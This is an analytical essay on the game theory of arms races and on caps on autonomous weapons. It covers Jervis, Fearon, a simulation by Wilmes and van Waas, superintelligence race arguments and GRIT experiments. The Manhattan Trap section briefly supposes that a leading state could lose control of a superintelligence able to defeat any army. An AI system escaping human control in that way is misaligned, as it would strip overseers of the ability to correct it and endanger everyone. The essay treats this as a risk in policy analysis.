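### Offensive advantage and weapons that look alike

Two features of military technology help determine which game the rivals are playing: whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

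Jervis separates two kinds of offensive advantage, the first of which concerns money. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the race levels off, as in Richardson's stable case. If attack is cheaper, each side needs a larger build-up to answer the other's, and the race escalates. For example, a defender that spends more than $3,000 to stop each of the Pentagon's $3,000 drones will fall behind even if it matches its rival's budget.

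The second kind concerns timing. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, a state that fears war has a reason to start one. A state that arms while its rival holds back could then win quickly and with few losses, which raises the payoff for arming alone from 2 towards 5 in the example. The state that holds back risks a quick defeat. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though neither government has become more aggressive.

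Leaders act on their beliefs about the balance between offence and defence, which can be wrong. Before 1914, the continental powers thought that the side that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, but machine guns and trenches gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made attack difficult, and Jervis observes that they began the war by preparing to defend themselves. Major powers have never fought each other with large numbers of autonomous weapons, so their governments could misjudge the balance as the continental powers did before 1914.

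If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, an agreement can ban the offensive types, and a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, for example with coastal guns, which cannot be used to invade. Many drones can either guard a base or attack one, so a state that buys them for defence looks like it is preparing to attack. The situation is worst when attacking is also easier than defending, because a peaceful state then has to buy the same weapons an aggressor would.

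Governments can change some of these conditions. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a Soviet Union that could survive a surprise attack would have less reason to launch one. With autonomous weapons, each side could similarly spread out or shelter the forces it relies on before cutting their number.

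### What repeated play can sustain

States usually revisit their arms decisions every year, so a state that cheats may suffer for it later. This can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Let δ, the discount factor, measure how much a state values the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next period is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Suppose that both states hold back, but one cheats. Its rival discovers the cheating after L periods, and both then arm for good. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, the cheat gets 5 in each of the first L periods and 1 in every period after that. The two policies are worth:

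Restraint: 3 / (1 − δ)

Cheating: (5 − 4δ^L) / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if δ^L is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, L can be at most 6, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Inspectors therefore have six years to find a violation if a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, but only six months if it discounts the future by 10 per cent a month.

Permanent punishment ends the agreement after a single violation or a single false report of one. If inspectors find cheating quickly, a shorter punishment is enough to deter it. The table gives results for δ = 0.9, where lasting restraint is worth 30.

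| Periods before discovery | Value of cheating if both then arm for good | Shortest punishment that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 2 periods |
| 3 | 20.8 | 5 periods |
| 6 | 28.7 | 21 periods |
| 7 | 30.9 | None is long enough |

If two states could discover cheating after one period, they could recover from a false alarm after two periods of arming. If discovery took six periods, they would need to threaten 21 periods of arming, and a false alarm would harm them far more. Fast detection therefore makes an agreement more forgiving as well as harder to cheat on. It does not guarantee that the states will reach an agreement, because joint arming is also self-sustaining in the repeated game.

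All of this assumes that the cheated state can still retaliate. Suppose instead that one undetected period of arming wins the contest, and the winner collects 5 in every later period. Cheating is then worth 50, against 30 for restraint. Restraint fails for every δ, and patience no longer helps, because a more patient state also puts more value on the winner's future payoffs.

The result is less stark if victory is uncertain. Suppose a side that cheats has some chance of winning outright after one period, and that otherwise its rival discovers the cheating and both arm for good. With δ at 0.9, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of victory is above about 44 per cent. It is less attractive if the war would destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain. An agreement can therefore hold when cheating would give one side an advantage, but not when it would probably decide a war.

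Jervis notes that small steps limit what a state can gain from one violation. Consider two states with 200 drones each that have agreed to cut to 40. If they cut all at once and one cheats by keeping all its drones, it has five times as many as the other. If they cut by 16 at a time and one skips the first step, it has 200 drones to the other's 184. The honest state can then stop cutting while it is only slightly behind.

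### Fearon's model of arming

Fearon considers the repeated prisoner's dilemma a poor model of an arms race because states cannot attack each other, so the victim of cheating always survives to punish the cheater, and because weapons do not accumulate from one period to the next. His own model includes both attack and accumulation. In each period, two states decide whether to build one more weapon. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, and the loser drops out of the game for good.

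If both have a weapons, the danger is that one of them builds another while the other does not. It would then have a + 1 weapons against a. This breakout is not enough for a successful attack if a + 1 is less than ma, or

a > 1 / (m − 1).

The two states build up to the lowest whole number of weapons that satisfies this condition and then stop. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage (m = 3), one weapon each is enough. If m is 2, they need two each, and if m is 1.5, they need three. As m approaches 1, so that the slightest lead wins, the number at which they stop rises without limit.

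In Fearon's model, states below the safe level cannot deter cheating by threatening to resume arming, because the victim may not survive to carry out the threat. In the example with m at 1.5, a state that skips a turn during the build-up faces certain attack or coercion. Fearon concludes that two such states cannot agree to stay at a lower level, even though both would be richer if they could.

Two rivals can keep a reduction if they start above the lowest safe level. Fearon gives an example from a version of the model in which extra weapons raise the chance of victory but do not guarantee it. Two states have settled at four weapons each, the lowest safe level at the time. A change in technology or in their ambitions then lowers that level to three. If either state cut alone, its rival would attack, but they could safely cut together. If both held many more weapons than they needed, and weapons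 cost a little to maintain, each could make the first cuts alone. Meadows' unilateral disarmament could therefore work when both states have a large surplus, but it could be disastrous near the minimum.

The lowest safe level of weapons depends on ambition as well as technology. It is zero if neither state values conquest enough to cover the cost of the weapons it would take. Richardson similarly argued that disarmament would not last without satisfaction.

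Equal numbers may also be the wrong target if only one of the two states wants to expand. Fearon finds that in a peaceful outcome, the state that wants only security has at least as many weapons as its rival, because it has to deter an attack and the other does not. In his five numerical examples, the total chance of war is between about 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs he chose and are not estimates for real states.

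Fearon's case for coordinated cuts depends on a version of his model in which weapons cost money to maintain, but he did not fully work that version out. If deterrence is expensive enough in that version, no level of arms is stable, because each state would rather gamble on a war that could end the expense.

### How low a joint cut can go

A simplified rule in the spirit of Fearon's model gives a rough idea of how far two equal states could reduce. Suppose a state can build b weapons before its rival responds, and attack pays only if it has more than r times as many weapons as the defender. At a weapons each, a breakout gives it a + b. The lowest safe level is therefore

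a = b / (r − 1).

If b is 20 and r is 1.5, the lowest safe level is 40. A state that broke out would have 60 weapons against its rival's 40, a ratio of exactly 1.5, which is not enough. If b is 100, the lowest safe level is 200. Two states with 300 weapons each could cut by nearly 87 per cent in the first case, but by only a third in the second. Cheap weapons that factories can build quickly have a high b, so an agreement has to leave more of them in place.

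The time it takes to detect a breakout and respond also affects b. If a factory makes 10 drones a month, b is 20 when the response comes after two months and 100 when it comes after ten. In this example, better inspection lowers each side's lowest safe level by 160 drones, from 200 to 40. If each state also has to allow for 30 drones that its rival may have hidden, that level rises from 40 to (20 + 30) / 0.5, or 100.

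A cap on autonomy needs a different calculation from a cap on numbers, because a factory adds a limited number of drones, while a software update can improve all the drones a state already has. Suppose that removing the need for human approval doubles what a drone can do in battle. If two states have equal forces and one updates all its drones overnight, it then has twice its rival's strength, whether each has 40 drones or 4,000. If a state gains by attacking whenever its advantage exceeds 1.5 to 1, no number of drones is safe.

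Whether a cap holds depends on the share of its force that a state can convert before its rival responds. If it converts half, its strength rises by 50 per cent, which is just within the limit. A cap could therefore hold if lifting it required slow physical changes to each drone, or if the rival could quickly lift its own cap in reply. Such a reply would restore the balance but end the restraint. Soldiers on both sides might also distrust a cap that the other side could remove overnight.

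These numbers depend on r, which nobody has measured for autonomous weapons. The value of r would vary with terrain, air defences and operator skill. The rule is mainly useful for identifying the facts a negotiator would need before proposing a ceiling.

### Whether disarmament can lead to war

In Fearon's model, a low level of arms is dangerous because a rival can conquer its victim. Intriligator and Brito's warning about disarming races concerns nuclear weapons and depends on the need to be able to retaliate. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) sets out their earlier model, which describes a missile war. Each side chooses how fast to fire and whether to aim at the other's missiles or its cities. Firing at missiles reduces the damage the enemy can do in return, and each side's missiles deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it.

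An invented example shows how disarmament could make war more likely. Suppose a surprise attack by either state would destroy half of the other's missiles, and 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. With 200 missiles each, 100 would survive, so neither side attacks. With 100 each, 50 would survive, which is just enough. If both states cut to 60, only 30 would survive. Neither could then deter the other, and in a crisis each would have a reason to strike first. An arms race from 60 back to 200 would restore deterrence, which is how Intriligator and Brito could claim that some arms races lead to peace.

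The 1986 critique, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, agrees that near-complete disarmament is hazardous if safety depends on the ability to inflict painful retribution. But in most of its alternative models, mutual cuts to moderate levels do not raise the risk of war and may well lower it. In at least one, mutual deterrence may be impossible whatever the number of weapons. The results depend so heavily on the assumptions that neither the critique's models nor the ones it disputes can settle how many missiles are enough. They do narrow the disagreement to the last stages of disarmament, which in the example means going below 100 missiles rather than leaving 200.

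A limit on autonomous weapons would rarely approach that point between nuclear powers, because they would keep their nuclear missiles. The limit might even make retaliation more certain, because autonomous systems that became good at finding submarines or mobile missile launchers would increase the share of an arsenal that a surprise attack could destroy. The first systems to limit for that purpose would be the ones that hunt nuclear forces, even if they were a small part of the total.

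### When inspection is itself a danger

Two states with more weapons than they need for safety could both save money by cutting, yet they rarely agree to do so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020), summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), attributes this to the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack it. If verifying compliance takes more access than the state can safely allow, the rivals will prefer to keep racing.

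Suppose that inspectors must visit 60 per cent of a state's drone bases to find cheating in time, but a rival that knows the layout of half the bases could destroy enough of them to win. No level of inspection would then both detect cheating in time and keep the state safe from such an attack. If the state hardens its bases so that a rival would need to know the layout of 70 per cent of them, an agreement becomes possible with inspections of between 60 and 70 per cent. Faster or less intrusive inspection could instead make an agreement possible by reducing the share of bases that inspectors must visit to less than 50 per cent.

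This complicates Jervis's more hopeful view that inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. Inspection does so only if the warning is worth more to the inspecting state than the secrets are to an attacker. Under the theory, an honest state also has a reason to refuse inspectors, so its rival cannot treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They ask how easily inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. International inspectors could enter nuclear power plants without learning much about the host's conventional forces. AI has spread much further, and its military and civilian forms look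 alike, so they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. They consider autonomous attack drones already hard to tell from peaceful ones.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against a general limit on AI. An agreement on one kind of armed drone would leave most of the economy alone, although inspectors might still need to examine the drone's targeting software. Governments can also make weapons easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easier to tell apart, although neither government did it to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree to build military AI on distinct hardware so that it is easier to distinguish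 too. Inspectors could then find military systems more easily, but would still have to check what each system was allowed to do.

### The Manhattan Trap and its limits

Katzke and Futerman apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to a race for superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). They grant their opponents' assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that under these assumptions a race threatens even the leader. A rival might attack before the leader finished, or the leader might lose control of a system that could defeat any army. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the government. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

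Their payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival holding back above one in nine. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The result depends mostly on the payoffs chosen. In the table, restraint alone is only one point worse than a joint race, yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. In another example in their paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They treat the two outcomes as equally bad and predict that the United States would race. In that example, restraint makes sense only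 if the chance of a Chinese project falls below 10 per cent, whereas under the payoff table it could be as high as 89 per cent. The race may still be a stag hunt, but verification would have to be far better than the table implies.

If a joint race were so dangerous that each state would rather submit than race the other, the game would be chicken. A government might then announce that it would race whatever its rival did, hoping the rival would submit. So even if a race would be catastrophic for everyone, cooperation is not necessarily the likely result.

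Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They accept that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible, partly because a state's conduct influences its rival. A state that visibly holds back may make its rival more likely to do the same. By the same reasoning, preparing to race as a precaution may lead the rival to race.

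Much of the case for a stag hunt is weaker for autonomous weapons. An accident with a drone swarm could still start a war, and a leader with an army of machines would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. But states that field such weapons do not expect to lose control of their whole future, so arming alone could look better to them than joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Arming is also harder to detect. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other states could observe, whereas a workshop can assemble small drones. They doubt that arms control could cover AI in general, and suggest separate agreements for systems such as autonomous military drones.

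The lower stakes also help, because a gradual improvement in drones gives the other side time to notice and respond, so the threat of retaliation can work as it does in the repeated game. Nuclear weapons can also protect a state. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with a huge conventional advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a nuclear power that kept to a limit on autonomous weapons while its rival cheated might lose a border war or an ally, but would probably survive to retaliate. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally lacks this protection. If it borders a stronger rival, it could lose a war because of a single undetected breakout.

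## A simulated race in autonomous weapons with a cap on autonomy

Wilmes and van Waas simulated thousands of pairs of rivals over 30 years, with and without a mutual cap on autonomy at level 5. Wilmes built the model from published research and interviews with Dutch defence experts for a master's thesis, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023).

### How the model works

The two nations are fictional. The leader starts with the larger economy and with more and better unmanned systems. The rising nation is poorer but usually grows faster. The leader also has stricter ethical standards, which the model represents as more operators for each system and longer training. Each run draws its values from ranges such as these:

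| | Leader | Rising nation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Unmanned systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Base number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Cost per member of staff | $50,000–250,000 | $10,000–100,000 |
| Time to revise the desired lead over the rival | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |

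The model has three linked subsystems. In the planning subsystem, each nation divides its defence budget between unmanned systems and everything else, and raises the budget if it cannot afford the systems it wants. The build-up subsystem is based on Richardson's equations. Each nation estimates its rival's stock, decides how large a lead it wants and orders more machines, which arrive after a delay and eventually wear out. The technology subsystem sets the quality of new machines, which depends on their autonomy and technical sophistication. AI advances and both economies grow at a preset pace, whatever the two nations do.

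A run counts as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rises by more than 50 per cent within five years. Wilmes measures spending as a share of GDP, so a rising nation whose economy grows by 5 per cent a year would have to increase its actual spending by about 14 per cent a year to meet this test, well above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent. The two nations never fight, and the winner is the one with the stronger fleet after 30 years, measured as the number of machines multiplied by their average effectiveness.

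### Results with and without the cap

Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times without a policy and 1,000 times with each policy. In the runs with a cap, neither nation may develop autonomy beyond level 5, at which a machine acts only after a human approves. In the runs with obstruction, the leader cuts its rival off from funding, skilled scientists and components such as computer chips whenever the rival catches up. The table's last column is calculated from the other three.

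| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races won by the leader | Other runs won by the leader | All runs won by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Mutual cap at level 5 | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

The cap prevents more than a quarter of the races, but the leader wins a much smaller share of those that remain. Wilmes and van Waas explain this as a shift from quality to numbers. A nation with better machines needs fewer of them. Suppose the leader has 1,000 drones, each worth two of its rival's, and the rival has 1,500. The leader's force is then worth 2,000 of the rival's drones, which puts it ahead. If a cap made all the drones equally effective, the leader would be behind by 1,000 to 1,500 and would need more than 500 extra drones to regain its lead.

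The leader is at a disadvantage in a contest of numbers because each of its machines needs more staff. At the midpoints of the ranges, the leader spends about 14 times as much as its rival on operators for each machine. Purchase prices could add to this disadvantage. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) writes that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. The Pentagon plans to buy cheap small drones to try to close that gap.

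The same substitution appears when the leader obstructs only one side of its rival's programme. In the thesis, limiting the rival's quality by denying it scientists and components reduces races only from 40 to 35 per cent of runs, and the leader wins fewer of them than it does without any policy. Limiting the rival's numbers by denying it funding reduces races to 14 per cent. These policies restrict only the rival, however, whereas an agreed ceiling would restrict both nations.

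### How far the shift to numbers would go

In Wilmes and van Waas's model, the cap limits autonomy but not technical sophistication. Autonomy accounts for between half and all of a machine's effectiveness, depending on the run, so in many runs a capped nation can still gain an edge from better sensors or processors. Wilmes and van Waas therefore overstate the cap's effect when they write that it forces nations to compete on quantity alone.

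The rising nation's advantage in staffing also fits poorly with the purpose of the cap. At the bottom of its range, the rising nation starts from a base of one operator per hundred machines. The model adds operators when autonomy is low, but the two nations still start from very different bases. If a person had to consider every attack, the rising nation would probably need far more operators in a large battle. An agreement that also set a minimum number of operators per machine could remove part of its advantage. Wilmes and van Waas similarly suggest that bringing the rising nation's standards for human control closer to the leader's might make races less intense.

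The war in Ukraine supports only part of the theory. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes exponential growth in the use of drones that people still pilot remotely, so a race in numbers can take place below level 5. But CNAS's *Battlefield Drones and the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine* (2025) describes both armies investing in cheap drones and autonomy at once. If states pursue quality and numbers together, a cap on quality may divert less effort into numbers than the model predicts. Armies at war have reasons to build everything they can, though, so peacetime rivals may behave differently.

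### Whether the leader is worse off

Wilmes and van Waas regard the cap as undesirable for the leader because its share of race victories falls from 26 to 12 per cent. The two percentages describe different sets of runs, since many pairs that race without a cap no longer race with one. A count per 1,000 runs avoids this problem:

| Outcome | No policy | Mutual cap |
|---|---|---|
| Race, leader wins | 104 | 35 |
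| Race, rising nation wins | 296 | 255 |
| No race, leader wins | 300 | 348 |
| No race, rising nation wins | 300 | 362 |

The leader wins 404 runs without a cap and 383 with one. It also loses fewer races with the cap, because fewer races occur. The small fall in its wins may be overstated, because the total of 404 is based on the leader winning 26 per cent of races. The study's separate figures for races driven by one or both nations average 24 per cent, which is also the figure in the thesis. At that rate, the leader wins 396 runs without a cap, only 13 more than with one.

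Wilmes tested three versions of the cap, and the published figures for the cap match the averages of the three. The timing of the cap matters more than is apparent from these averages.

| When the cap begins | Runs with an arms race | Races won by the leader | All runs won by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| At the start | 24% | 10% | 40% |
| After 15 years | 30% | 15% | 40% |
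| When either nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 36% |

A cap from the start prevents two-fifths of the races and leaves the leader's overall chances unchanged. If the nations wait to adopt the cap until one of them reaches level 5, they prevent fewer races and the leader does somewhat worse. According to the text of the thesis, the leader wins only about a third of the runs with a cap, but the table in the thesis does not support this. With 1,000 runs per version, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

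These figures support an early cap more strongly than Wilmes and van Waas do. If two rivals can avoid many races without much change in who comes out ahead, both can save money and keep roughly the same relative position, which is one of the main arguments for mutual reduction. The averages may still hide large losses for some leaders, especially those that rely on a few excellent machines.

A leader that cared only about winning would prefer to obstruct its rival, because it then wins 85 per cent of all runs. The model makes this option look far too attractive because obstruction always succeeds and carries no penalty. Real obstruction can fail, and Wilmes and van Waas note that Dutch chips reached Iranian drones despite sanctions. Their examples of obstruction include embargoes, disinformation campaigns and the assassination of scientists. Some of these could provoke a war, which the model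 cannot represent. Races disappear when both nations obstruct each other because each denies the other the means to race, so this result is weak evidence of what they would agree to.

### Whether the cap makes races worse

The study's abstract says that most runs lead to arms races, but its table shows them in 40 per cent of runs. The abstract makes an exception for runs in which the leader keeps a strong economy and the rising nation cannot develop advanced systems. Most of the other runs may have led to races, but the study gives no separate figure for them. The thesis also casts doubt on the economic part of the exception, because the leader's economy grew faster than average in the runs with races, and slower only in the most extreme ones.

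Wilmes and van Waas also write that removing competition on quality "exacerbates arms races", although races become rarer under the cap. Both statements can be true if the remaining races involve larger build-ups. The table counts races but doesn't measure their size, so it doesn't show whether they do. Parts of the thesis contain the stronger claim that the cap produces more races than no policy, which contradicts the thesis's own table and its statement that a cap from the start reduces races by 40 per cent.

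Wilmes uses these results to argue, against Meadows, that disarming during a race for autonomy might not work. The model gives little support for so broad a conclusion, because Meadows proposed reducing the arms that drive the escalation, whereas the cap leaves each side free to build as many machines as it likes. Even this partial limit makes races less common in the simulation.

The 40 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the risk of a real arms race. In 29 per cent of the runs without a policy, at least one nation spends more than 46 per cent of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes treats as extreme. All of these runs are races, and they account for nearly three-quarters of the races without a policy. Only about 15 per cent of the remaining runs are races. Wilmes also gave every value in a range the same chance of selection, however plausible it was. The percentages therefore describe how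 the model behaves across its assumptions.

### Slower reactions and better estimates

In runs that produce an arms race, both nations revise the lead they want more quickly than average. A quick response prompts a quick counter-response, so more rounds of building fit into 30 years. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could ease tensions and persuade both sides to wait longer before ordering more machines.

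Part of this effect may come from the definition of a race. If each side's reactions raise defence spending as a share of GDP by 12 per cent a year, it grows by 76 per cent in five years, which counts as a race. If both sides react half as fast and it rises by 6 per cent a year, it grows by 34 per cent in five years, which does not count, but by 79 per cent in ten. The slower build-up reaches about the same level later, though a real government could use the extra time to check its intelligence or negotiate.

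Waiting longer to order weapons differs from the delay that Faria and Martynyuk studied, because a government can have up-to-date information and still respond slowly. The evidence that slower reactions prevent races is indirect. Wilmes compared average values in runs with and without races, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the result. An algorithm that searched for conditions shared by the races found short reaction times, a small initial arsenal in the rising nation and a slight tendency for that nation to overestimate its rival. Together, these conditions described only a quarter of the races.

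Misperception can start a race between states that would be content with parity. If each has 100 drones but believes that its rival has 125, each builds 25 more. If both keep overestimating by 25 per cent, each will then put its rival's stock at 156 and build again. With accurate counts, both would have stayed at 100, so exchanges of information could prevent some races even between states that have not agreed on a limit. In the model, a nation may misjudge its rival's stock by up to 25 per cent in either direction, and the error never changes. Wilmes acknowledges that real errors can grow, as in the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in ballistic missiles. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) lets each state's estimated strength change over time along with its true strength.

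### What the model leaves out

Both nations always obey the cap because the model stops their AI development at level 5. They cannot cheat or keep better software in reserve, so they do not need inspectors. Each machine's autonomy is also fixed when it is built, so the leader has to replace its old fleet to improve it. This overstates the leader's difficulty in keeping up, since a real state could update much of its fleet with new software. Because the model excludes such updates, it also leaves out the sudden breakout that makes a cap on autonomy so hard to trust.

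Some of the simulation's starting ranges are far from the situation of today's powers. The rising nation's economy starts at no more than $2 trillion, a small fraction of China's. The leader starts with at most 5,000 machines, while the Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands. The results may not hold for two large economies that can both afford to compete on the number of machines.

Wilmes and van Waas leave diplomacy, trade, alliances, war and other countries out of their model. The model does not separate offensive from defensive weapons, so it cannot test a ban on the offensive ones. Because it does not include war, it also cannot show whether the cap would make either side less tempted to strike first.

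The most important missing test is of an agreed limit on both numbers and autonomy, which would stop nations from weakening the cap by substituting numbers for autonomy. Wilmes and van Waas doubt that a limit on numbers could work in practice because armies can quickly adapt civilian drones. Their objection is a reason to expect cheating, but it does not show what would happen if both sides complied. The combined limit is worth testing because denying the rising nation funding prevents so many races in the model.

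### Later models

Recent work fills some of these gaps but does not model capped weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which has no simulation, argues that smaller wars speed up the spread of military AI, including among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Two rivals that kept to a cap could therefore still face better weapons from elsewhere. The analysis also questions the label "arms race" and says it is uncertain how much this spread raises the risk of war between great powers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which language models act as national leaders, and these do include messages, trade agreements and attacks.

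*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds secret advances, paid monitoring and the right to refuse an agreement. It models a mutual pause in developing the most advanced AI, not weapons. In its main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The computing power available to both keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and respond, and deterring cheating takes more monitoring.

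After 18.9 months in the example, the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible for 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. Countries that are more alike have less time to cooperate. For example, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. These times depend on assumed payoffs and rates of growth, and Gan presents them as an illustration.

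A cap on autonomous weapons could weaken in the same way. Civilian AI would keep improving while the weapons stayed at level 5, so a state might need less and less time to make them more autonomous. Inspections that were adequate when the cap began could be too slow a few years later. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn, so a real agreement could become unworkable sooner than the example suggests.

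## Experiments with people and with language models

In Wilmes and van Waas's simulation, the program forces both nations to obey the cap. In experiments, people and, more recently, language models decide for themselves whether to disarm. Many of the experiments with people tested a proposal, published in 1962 by the American psychologist Charles Osgood, that one side start reducing its arms without waiting for an agreement.

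### Osgood's proposal

Osgood called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state makes a small conciliatory move, announces it and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, the moves get larger, as *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022) explains. A reciprocated unilateral step is a move of this kind in which a state cuts its arms without an agreement, to invite a matching cut.

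Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules for the state that goes first. In short, they are:

- Take greater risks only to the extent that the rival responds.
- Vary the steps in kind and in place, using science, trade and culture as well as disarmament.
- Do not let the rival predict a step before its announcement.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.
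- Announce each step publicly in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and ask for some response.
- Keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or tensions rise elsewhere.

Osgood also wanted the state to choose steps that its rival could verify and to keep enough weapons to retaliate. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes the steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

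The first rule, which ties the steps to the rival's response, is compatible with the last, which is to continue without one, if an unmatched step leads to another of the same size. Suppose two states have 200 drones each, and an attack is worthwhile only for a state with more than 1.5 times as many drones as its rival. If one state scraps ten drones at a time and the other never responds, the first can safely take six steps, each an attempt to start a mutual reduction. It then has 140 drones, and its rival's advantage is 1.43 to 1. A seventh step would raise the advantage to 1.54 to 1. If 1.1 to 1 were enough for victory, the state could safely take only one step.

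### Tests with human players

The standard prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of GRIT because it has no small steps. Players can only cooperate completely or defect completely, as Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues pointed out in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*. In *Inducing Trust*, Pilisuk and Skolnick (1968) instead gave players missiles that they could convert into factories a few at a time. Both players did well if both converted, but a player who kept more missiles than the other could profit at the other's expense. Some players faced another participant, and others faced a strategy that the experimenters had set in advance. Players cooperated more with a strategy that made small, consistent concessions than with another participant.

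Svenn Lindskold, an American psychologist, tested separate parts of GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s. He generally found that people cooperated more after an opponent announced that it intended to cooperate, as long as its actions consistently matched its words. The strategy could also produce cooperation after a period of hostile play. This last result matters most for an arms race, because both sides have already acted with hostility.

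These experiments are better evidence of how a rival would respond to concessions than of whether the state that goes first would keep making them. A preset strategy makes its next concession on schedule, however badly the last one went, but a government would have to decide each time whether to continue. Under Osgood's last rule, it should continue even when the policy appears to be failing.

Santa Barbara (1972) avoided this problem by examining how real pairs of players reached stable cooperation or conflict in various games. The pairs that reached high levels of cooperation used what the thesis calls a "cautious trust strategy", which combined cooperative signals with firmness. This supports Osgood's combination of concessions and retaliation. But the players chose their own strategies, so the successful pairs may have contained people who were already more willing to cooperate.

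Later work has tested parts of GRIT, but there seems to be no modern replication of the whole. Zahedzadeh (2013) let people talk face to face and exchange proposals before a trust game, in which one player has to rely on another who could profit from betrayal. Talking helped even though nobody could enforce a promise. This supports Osgood's use of announcements, although a government's public statement is a weaker signal than a face-to-face conversation.

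### Matching a rival's moves, and misreading them

A player who always cooperates is easy to exploit. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the opponent gets 5 in every period by arming and only 3 by holding back. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier tournament in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative ones.

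Tit-for-tat, which became famous after winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, avoids this. It cooperates in the first period and then copies the opponent's previous move. An opponent that arms gains an advantage for one period at most. But tit-for-tat also copies mistakes. In the table, both states follow tit-for-tat, and in year 1 State A wrongly believes that State B has armed.

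| Year | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back, but A believes it armed |
| 2 | Arms in reply to year 1 | Holds back |
| 3 | Holds back | Arms in reply to year 2 |
| 4 | Arms in reply to year 3 | Holds back |

The states keep taking turns arming until one makes another mistake. Each gets 5 in one year and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may get both states to stop arming, but it is just as likely to leave both arming every year. If each state keeps misreading an occasional move, each will arm in half of all years in the long run, and the average payoff will fall to 2.25. Better intelligence delays the first mistake but does not change this long-run average unless it prevents all mistakes.

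A state can limit the damage from misread moves by sometimes forgiving. If a rival arms once and then holds back again, it gains 2 in the first year (5 rather than 3) and loses 3 the next year if the other state retaliates (0 rather than 3). If both states value future years as much as the present one, retaliating two times out of three is enough to cancel the gain. They can therefore forgive a third of apparent violations at random without letting either side gain by cheating. A misread move then leads to two retaliations on average before one side forgives.

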